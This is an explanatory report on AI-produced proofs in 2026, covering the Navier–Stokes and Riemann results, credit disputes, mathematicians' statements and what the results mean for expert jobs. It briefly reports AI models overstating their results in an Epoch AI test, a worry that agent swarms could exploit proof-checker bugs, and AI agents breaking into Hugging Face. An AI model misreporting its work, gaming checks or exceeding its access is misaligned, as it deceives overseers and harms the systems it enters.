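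Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official version of the problem, which allows four answers. In statements A and B, the fluid's motion stays smooth forever without an outside force. In statements C and D, the motion can break down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The fluid in the proof starts at rest. A force stirs up a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, shrinking and speeding up so that its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the argument in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, so OpenAI had a machine-checked proof before the announcement.

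The theorem is true, but many specialists did not regard it as the answer they had been looking for, because most of them had been studying fluids with no outside force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) that the Clay problem was settled but the most important problem was still unsolved. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method could never work without an outside force. Diego Córdoba, who had pioneered the approach with a force, replied that every fluid we know of is subject to one.

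Fefferman's text had included the force for 26 years, so OpenAI had not invented an easier problem. But the opening paragraph of its announcement describes a singularity in "the dynamics of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion" without mentioning the force, which first appears several paragraphs later. A reader who stopped early would have believed that OpenAI had proved the stronger theorem.

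Such a reader might also have overestimated the result's practical value. OpenAI mentioned aircraft design, weather forecasting and blood flow, all of which use the equations. But five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) had written that settling the problem either way would not radically change how anyone models the weather.

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

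The agents wrote the mathematics, but OpenAI's researchers directed the search. They chose the problems and assigned the four statements to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to a bumblebee's. It is fair to call the proof autonomous, but the researchers guided the work as the head of a research group would.

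OpenAI aimed its agents at all six open Millennium problems and a few others, and Navier–Stokes was the only Millennium problem for which it reported a solution. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens (word fragments) the agents produced would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that price.

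### The credit dispute

Both AI-assisted teams that raced towards this result built on the work of two people who had hardly used AI. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a new technique in his 2021 doctoral thesis, supervised by Córdoba. The two stack infinitely many smooth flows, each finer than the last. Tao (2026) explains that the coarse layers amplify the fine ones exponentially, so each new layer takes over just before the blowup. By 2023 Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. However, their force was rough, and the Clay problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Fefferman calling the pair the heroes of the story.

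Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, set out to make the force smooth. They worked privately, with no agreement between their employers. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and they put their drafts into Codex. After most of a year of slow progress, they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations in mid-August and had verified it in Lean by 22 August. They planned to spend weeks making the AI's proof readable. But rumours spread, and they published late on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". OpenAI made its announcement about twelve hours later.

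Buckmaster says he learned in calls with OpenAI on 6 September that its model had found a blowup with a smooth force. This alarmed him because hardly anyone else was taking that route, and he did not think a model given only the problem would find it within days. He says the callers first described very little human input, then later revealed a whole team and a series of easier problems. When he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, he got no answer. He alleges that when he said he planned to go public, a researcher asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster stresses that he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and that he is not accusing anyone.

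OpenAI says it heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the Millennium problems had been solved, and decided to try its new model on all of them. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its result on frictionless fluids needed no force, unlike theirs. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair came first on the Euler equations with a force, and says it offered them a joint announcement and a look at its prompts.

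OpenAI first wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's September 2026 article "Why would you ruin your career?".

The choice of route is weak evidence of copying, because the model could have found the route in public sources. The official problem includes the force, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's paper also places its construction in a line of research that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

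Whether the pair's drafts were used to train the model is harder to settle, because outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data. Popular AI found no evidence that they were, but noted that OpenAI may train on data from personal Codex accounts unless the user opts out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) pointed out that any scientist who puts unpublished work into an AI company's tools now has to consider this.

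Neither side disputes that the rumour started OpenAI's effort. A team that hears a problem has just been solved learns that current tools can solve it, which is valuable when an attempt costs millions of dollars. The claim "solved in 88 hours" is accurate, but it leaves out years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and the rumour that prompted the attempt.

### October: 372 results at once

OpenAI's October release is harder to judge because of its size. Leech and colleagues counted withdrawals and repairs affecting under 5% of the results. That is probably a minimum, because mathematicians could not have read hundreds of papers carefully in four days. The release is still a great improvement on DeepMind's Aletheia ten months earlier, when experts found most of the answers they graded fundamentally flawed.

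OpenAI claimed full solutions for only about 234 of the 372 open problems in its release, so a headline that AI had solved all 372 would have overstated it. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much the AI did on its own, since OpenAI published so few of its prompts, and how important the results are, since specialists have to judge that one result at a time.

### November: the Riemann hypothesis

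On 20 November 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. The problem Silvestre considered most important had stayed open for two more months. The September theorem about OpenAI's method remains true, so the new proof must use a different method. With Matei Coiculescu they also proved a blowup for the Euler equations without a force, in a paper that people can read. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed that day's results by how well mathematicians had digested them, with the most famous last.

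The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow but follow no obvious pattern. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis, if true, limits how far off that estimate can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Similar limits would hold for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

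Anthropic had approached the Riemann hypothesis cautiously in August. When asked to try to resolve it, an unreleased version of Claude had instead proved a new result about a related question. Anthropic said that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself". Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument, and Claude and another employee wrote it in Lean.

Alpöge made the November announcement personally. He wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof "working with Claude", and posted it on his own website as code instead of a paper, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reported. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several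 proof-checking programs had accepted every step. The organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code also covers a generalisation to a wider family of functions.

The hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can say why. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

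Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited the AI, while Williams's headline credited the mathematician. In Alpöge's own account, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So in November, at least, the company did not simply ask Claude for a proof, as an official might conclude from the Euronews headline. A version of Claude had received roughly that request in August and failed.

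### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which relies only on the definitions, earlier results and a few basic axioms. If the kernel accepts a file, the statement in it is true as written, so nobody has to read 17 million lines or trust the AI that produced them.

The kernel itself could contain a bug. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, wrote that such bugs seem to cause trouble only in examples people have built to exploit them. Another worried that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might find and use one. This is a good reason to run several checkers written by different people, as the mathematicians did for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean Kernel Arena has publicly compared such checkers since April 2026.

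A more likely problem is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its readers think. In Lean, subtracting one counting number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks like a famous conjecture but has a trivial proof. The assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion can be proved. A person who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

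Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem usually takes far less work than reading the proof, and people can do part of it in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so they could not have worded it to fit that proof. Even so, on the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) cautioned in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would have to confirm what Alpöge had proved.

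A proof can match the official problem exactly and still leave mathematicians dissatisfied, as happened in September. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem as Fefferman had written it, but most experts cared more about a fluid with no outside force. A proof checker could not have detected that preference.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new. Anthropic put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean around the start of September 2026, and Lean accepted it although Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. The certificate for an original discovery would look the same. A Lean file doesn't record who had the idea, how many attempts failed, or how often a person stepped in.

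Researchers have started to use Lean to claim theorems before they can explain them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who writes for Computational Complexity, compared this to a time-stamp. Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result in September because Lean had not finished checking it. A funder may therefore learn that Lean has verified a proof long before anyone can explain what the proof contributes. Tao had warned of this problem on 3 September, writing that an AI solution might settle Navier–Stokes in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

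### The sceptics' record

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, said that the subject was "quite 'safe'" and that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". Fortnow quoted him in Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) and did not disagree, but warned that the state of the art can change quickly. Fortnow added that only a few months earlier he would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem.

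Three months later, the mathematicians who reviewed the unit distance proof credited the model with "original, ingenious ideas". Hairer had accurately reported what he had seen, but a student who relied on the word "safe" was relying on a forecast that had begun to fail by May. Fortnow's guess that AI would get better at proving theorems "slower rather than faster" held up no better.

Journalists also made statements that were accurate when written but soon became misleading. On 11 June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results under a subheading that said they "challenge AI's promise" for the fluid equations and suggest a more human path. Within three months, AI systems had made a lot of progress using an approach that two humans had started. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*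 described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to being solved than a week before. This was a fair correction for excited readers, and Anthropic had made the same point about its own result, but it was useless as a guide to the next three months.

The August essay on Schneier's site claimed that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". As a judgement of their ability to prove theorems, this did not hold up past the autumn. Its narrower claim was that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is consistent with that claim because it extended a framework that people had built. Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof is too, because nobody has understood all of it. The essay was also well hedged, with a guess that AI would learn to do truly novel mathematics "sooner rather than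 later".

One sceptical forecast that still stands is Fortnow's long-held doubt that anyone will soon settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. OpenAI's agents attempted it in September, along with other Millennium problems, but it was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture".

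| Date | Claim | Who checked it, and how fast | What held up | What was overstated or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reach silver at the Olympiad | Lean and two mathematicians, before the announcement; methods published almost 16 months later | The score | Comparison with pupils: up to three days per problem, translation by hand |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and DeepMind models reach gold | Markers chosen by OpenAI; official coordinators for DeepMind | Both scores | Google's product was weaker than its medal-winning model |
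| October 2025 | GPT-5 solves ten open Erdős problems | Bloom, within a day or two | A good literature search | Novelty: the solutions were in print |
| February 2026 | Hairer: mathematics is "quite 'safe'" | Later AI results, from May | His report of what he had seen | The forecast |
| May 2026 | OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Nine outside mathematicians | Truth and novelty | Little; the 48% rerun rate covers one problem |
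| August 2026 | Ten results from OpenAI | Lean, at release | The theorems | Novelty and credit; no attempt count |
| August 2026 | Schneier's site: AI "nowhere near" experienced mathematicians | Later AI results, from September | Possibly the narrow claim about new theory | The broad comparison |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves Navier–Stokes | Lean, before the announcement | The theorem, with an outside force | Importance, autonomy and credit |
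| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes 372 results | Mathematicians, over the first four days and since | All but three, after four days | About 37% were not full solutions; prompts for only ten |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Several proof checkers, in one day | The theorem | Press accounts of autonomy; no readable proof |

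## Do solved problems show that human experts can be spared?

Since November 2026, nobody can defend mathematicians' jobs by saying that AI can't do hard mathematics. An official who wants to save money might now reason as follows. AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, so it can solve the easier ones too. Governments pay mathematicians to solve problems, and AI can do that work, so a country needs fewer mathematicians. Mathematics is also about as hard as thinking gets, so the country probably needs fewer experts in other subjects as well.

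Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a White House report that makes a similar argument. The report proposed moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Michael Harris of Columbia University and Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University pointed a reporter to the report.

An AI that solves the hardest problems may still fail at easier ones, because people and machines find different problems hard. The mathematicians who set the First Proof test had already solved all ten of its problems, yet the referees accepted no AI answer to three of them. The models in that test were public by late May, the same month an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Internal models are stronger, which explains some of the difference in results. But the conjecture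 had also lasted eighty years partly because most people had tried to prove it rather than disprove it.

In August, Timothy Gowers noticed that almost all of the most celebrated AI results in maths were counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. To refute a conjecture, a model needs to find only one object that breaks it, while a proof has to cover every case. Gowers added that the models could also prove difficult statements, and in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the pattern he noticed no longer marks a limit on what AI can do. AI still fails on most problems, though. OpenAI published results on only about 9% of the open problems it attempted for its October release.

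### "Don't believe the hype"

The first mathematicians to organise a response objected mainly to drawing conclusions about everything else from results in mathematics. Harris, Ochigame and Ursula Martin of Oxford decided to write a common statement "in a pub, during a conference in Cambridge", Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology told the university's news site, Cursor, in *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met in Leiden, including philosophers, historians and people who had worked in industry and government. A group of sixteen then spent eight months drafting the text. Portegies ran the process, looking for points on which people with very different opinions agreed.

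They published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, the world body for mathematics, endorsed it, and 2,616 people had signed it by 19 June. By August, Harris, who had helped to start the declaration, was calling it "something of a consensus among mathematicians" in *mathematics is not rational really*, published in Silicon Reckoner.

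Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the drafters told policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and advised consulting experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting. The heading reached newspapers through AFP's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

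Their most specific charge was that companies present success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning. Companies like to train AI on mathematics because a program can check formal proofs without human help, so a model can get almost unlimited feedback. The drafters pointed out that the rationale for this training often also includes the assumption that skill at proving theorems will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. Portegies told Cursor more bluntly that companies like to suggest that a model which can solve mathematical problems can solve everything. He thought AI was good at applying ideas from one area of mathematics to another, but had more difficulty developing new theories and was weaker still outside mathematics.

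The autumn's proofs don't refute the drafters, who never said that AI couldn't prove theorems. They urged professional organisations to prepare for someone claiming a major result by unconventional means, and suggested requiring automated proofs to include a human description of the central argument. Five months later, Levent Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as code and could not provide such a description.

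Consulting mathematicians is more useful for judging a result than for predicting the next one. Specialists found within hours or days that GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions were already in print, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem needed an outside force. But a minister who had asked Martin Hairer about the future in February would have heard that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". Mathematicians also have jobs to protect, so a minister should discount their claims about their own usefulness, as he would a company's press release.

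### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

In a July lecture in Philadelphia, Terence Tao asked his audience to assume that AI would soon perform "a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks successfully", and to think about what mathematics is for rather than how good AI is (Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026)). Mathematicians want answers, but they also want to understand the world and to build a community. For a long time, solving a hard problem served all these goals. Tao warned that this was ending, and that mathematicians were very close to having a major result which "no human can understand and explain". Four months later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fitted that description.

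On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medallists, including Hairer, published a joint statement. Tao (2026) posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and regretted that the signatories had not had time to consult widely, as the Leiden group had done. The medallists began by accepting that language models can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

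The medallists argue that, until recently, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, because the old ones had failed. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof until a student could learn it from a textbook, and a few of the ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. The medallists therefore call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A proxy is an easily observed substitute for something harder to observe, as exam marks are for learning. Marks stop being informative if pupils can get the answers in advance. The medallists fear that AI companies are producing answers without the understanding, and that people won't develop the ideas behind large numbers of machine-made results.

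If they are right, the official has misdescribed what governments were paying for, which was people who understand mathematics well enough to use it, extend it and teach it. Governments counted solved problems because those were easy to see.

Other mathematicians had made similar points in more technical terms. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, described human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, described one of his own theorems that was easy to state and prove. The hard part had been sensing that something like it should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to express.

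In June the main complaint, made by the Leiden drafters, was that companies overstated what their systems could do. By September it was that the companies were pursuing the wrong goal, and the medallists who made it said that the systems could do what was claimed. The later complaint is harder to test, because another famous proof wouldn't answer it. The medallists don't say how a funder could measure understanding, or what evidence would persuade them that fewer experts were enough.

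William Thurston, another Fields medallist, made the same argument in 1994, which suggests that mathematicians did not invent it in response to AI's growing capability. Early in his career he quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but he explained the ideas badly. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it died out. He concluded that people had wanted to understand the theorems for themselves, not only to know that they were true. This is one man's recollection of one small field, but it describes what the medallists fear, even though no AI was involved.

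The statement also showed a change of mind by Tao, who had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now called the video "that infamous advertisement". In the same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics.

### Replies to the medallists

More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' statement by 16 September, but several mathematicians and economists rejected parts of it. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but declined to sign, mainly because he didn't accept that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding so that they can solve problems to those who solve problems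 to gain understanding. He thinks the field has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong.

Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of others, but had never paid him. His research group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and it lost one of its main motivations when language models succeeded without that knowledge.

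By his argument, the official is partly right about many mathematicians, because AI now does what they most enjoy. But their enjoyment matters to a government funder mainly because it affects who will train for the job.

Gowers also recalled trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven, starting with cubes. He failed, but he discovered a rule about differences between successive powers that later helped him at school. He learned this even though Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so beginners can still learn from problems that AI has solved. Doctoral students have a harder time, because a thesis normally needs a new result, and AI is solving the manageable open problems that supervisors used to give them.

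Proofs and Prompts published two more replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Its proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He also compared proving theorems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and which anyone can now do with a satellite receiver. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, drew a similar comparison with library shelves, where readers used to find good books next to the one they were looking for.

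Nguyen's comparison is strongest for people who only use a result. An engineer can rely on a verified theorem without understanding its proof, as a sailor relies on satellite navigation. However, the people who design, repair and improve the satellites still need to understand them. The comparison therefore suggests that a country could manage with fewer navigators, but it doesn't show how many people who understand navigation the country needs.

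The other reply came from Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agreed that mathematics is about understanding but found the statement naive, since nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' aims. He also blamed universities and journals, which for decades have rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish. He found it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what these institutions reward. He questioned the assumption that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems without improving in other ways.

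Doğan's criticism applies to funders too. If a funder ranks departments by the number of theorems they publish, OpenAI's October release looks like the output of a large university, produced without a university's salary costs. A funder who believes mathematicians do more than publish theorems needs a way to credit their other work.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks mathematicians can do that themselves. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) objected to the medallists' claim that the outcome depends largely on the people who control AI. He saw no argument for it, and expected more to depend on how well mathematicians adapt. They can give status, pay and promotion to people who explain theorems that an AI has already proved. Cowen also expected funding for mathematics and interest in it to rise considerably, "at least in the medium term", because mathematics suddenly matters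 more.

This accepts the official's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. If proofs become easy to produce, people who know which proofs to ask for and how to use them may become more valuable, just as accountants did not disappear when spreadsheets made adding up easy. But Cowen gave no figures for his forecast, and universities control only part of the money. They can promote someone who explains theorems well, but they can't restore a post that a government has cut.

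### Tsimerman's forecast

Both Cowen's optimism and the medallists' case assume that people will keep an advantage in something. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, doubts it. He told Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that AI "will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years", which means by July 2028. The forecast covers more than writing proofs. When Understanding AI suggested to him that machines would never invent new theories, he was sceptical. He replied that people had first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do competition problems but never research.

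Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI, which benefits when people believe such forecasts. He has also given something up because of his belief. He no longer takes graduate students because he worries that they would prepare for a career that may not exist. If many supervisors do the same, the number of mathematicians will fall whether or not the forecast comes true.

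Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same ceremony, predicted the opposite. He expects people to supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in the technical details, and said that as AI improves, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Deng later signed the medallists' statement. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg described this kind of redefinition in 2014, saying that once a laptop can do a calculation, mathematicians stop counting it as research and move on to something else.

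So far, the autumn's results fit Deng's description fairly well. Alpöge guided the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's agents extended a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had invented. But Ellenberg's pattern can continue only while people still do something better than AI. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Understanding AI that mathematicians tend to comment on what AI can do now without considering where it is heading. He thought the evidence was consistent both with AI reaching a ceiling and with it eventually producing genuinely new mathematics.

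Even if Tsimerman is right, mathematicians might still have plenty to do. Daniel Litt imagined a library containing a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who could find and explain any of them. He thinks mathematicians would rush in, ask questions and keep working until they understood the answers. That seems likely, but it shows only that people would want to do mathematics, and a government could still ask why it should pay for it. The Leiden drafters had answered in June that people need expert knowledge to use mathematics effectively and to find worthwhile new questions. That answer would also fail if the guides could do both.

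### The Royal Society letter

In September some mathematicians used what they had seen of AI's progress to support a warning about safety. Ben Green of Oxford wrote on Tao's blog that discussions of AI's dangers repeatedly raised the question "isn't this just hype from the AI companies"? Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, answered that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse.

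The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and asked the Royal Society to declare an emergency. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). The signatories also addressed the suspicion that they were selling something, writing near the start, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the industry.

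According to a Ukrainian summary by Коваленко (2026), *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, the mathematicians wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic already matched leading mathematicians in many areas and might soon surpass human ability. They also expected rapid progress in hacking, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation, and argued that people should not dismiss warnings about these risks as exaggeration. They did not propose a plan for regulation or a moratorium.

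The letter is good evidence about mathematics, because its signatories can judge the results and have no stake in the companies that produced them. It makes it very hard to argue that AI's mathematical progress is mostly marketing. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the signatories infer from mathematics what AI will do in other fields. Three months earlier, the Leiden drafters had objected to companies making that inference. The inference needs separate evidence, whether the person making it wants to sell a product or raise an alarm. Some evidence already existed for hacking, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

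The letter also gives the official no support for cutting posts. Its signatories worry that AI is improving too fast for society to respond, and a government that agreed would probably want more people who can judge these systems.

### From tasks to jobs

Two reactions to the Navier–Stokes announcement, both in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), show how easily a claim about a task becomes a claim about a job. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, told students at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession "that might not even exist". The results support Aaronson, who was describing one thing that mathematicians do, but Ono was describing the whole profession.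 The 2016 forecast that hospitals could stop training radiologists also treated one task, reading scans, as the whole job.

A department of ten mathematicians might spend 40% of its time proving theorems, 20% explaining proofs to other people, and 40% teaching and deciding what to work on. If AI takes over all the proving, six people can do the remaining work, and an administrator might cut four posts. But AI also produces many more proofs than the department did. If the explaining triples, from two people's work to six people's, the department needs ten people again.

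The figures are invented, but they show that the official has to know how much explanation the new proofs need and how much of it AI can provide. Alpöge's failure to get a readable version of the Riemann proof suggests that proofs can need a lot of explanation and that AI doesn't yet provide enough. But a funder may decide that nobody needs most of these proofs explained.

Outside mathematics, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents complete, real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

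Anyone who still quotes the 2.5% figure is seriously understating what AI can do. The rise also weakens what Portegies said in June about AI's limitations outside mathematics. These projects are a much better guide to paid work than an olympiad medal, because someone paid a professional to do them.

Clients still need to know which results are good. Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and the client hires the professional if the AI fails. With a 41.3% success rate, the average cost per project is $20 for the AI attempt, $587 for the professional to redo the failures, and whatever it costs to check the AI's work. The client saves money if checking costs less than $393 per project. With a 2.5% success rate, checking would have to cost less than $5. So AI became useful for far more projects in about a year, but mostly for people who can recognise good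 work cheaply, and in many fields that takes an expert.

Lean does the checking for proofs almost for free, but no program can do it for a typical freelance project or for most research.

Epoch AI tested two models on research of this kind in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked them to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports, and a reader without expertise might have believed them.

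A Claude Fable model had refuted the Jacobian conjecture only three months before Epoch AI published. The most likely reason for the contrast is that ideas for training AI are harder to test. Anyone could quickly confirm the counterexample, but a researcher must run an expensive experiment and interpret the results to find out whether a training idea works. Making many attempts helps a model much less when it can't easily tell good ideas from bad ones.

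This was one task, and both models now have successors. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. The human method was already in those models' training data, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. A test of originality stops working once the answer enters the training data, so outsiders have to keep finding recent discoveries that aren't in it.

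Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan concluded from evidence like this, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

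AI improved about sixteenfold in thirteen months at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which people have to judge, so it can advance quickly even at work that no program can check. Kapoor and his colleagues expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. On that view, a government that cuts expert posts because of a proof is acting before its own institutions have learned to do without the experts.

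## How did claims about other sciences fare when outsiders checked them?

Mathematicians could confirm Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day because programs checked it. In most other sciences, an outsider who doubts a company's claim has to wait for a storm, heat powders in a furnace or follow patients for years. An exaggerated claim tends to last until the check is finished, so the time and money needed for checking can matter as much as the company's honesty.

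### Hurricane forecasts

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days by looking at what happened. The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast for each storm every six hours, giving the storm's expected position and wind strength up to five days ahead. Afterwards the center works out where the storm went and measures how many miles off each forecast was. It scores computer models in the same way, so a company cannot choose the storms, leave out its failures or score its own forecasts.

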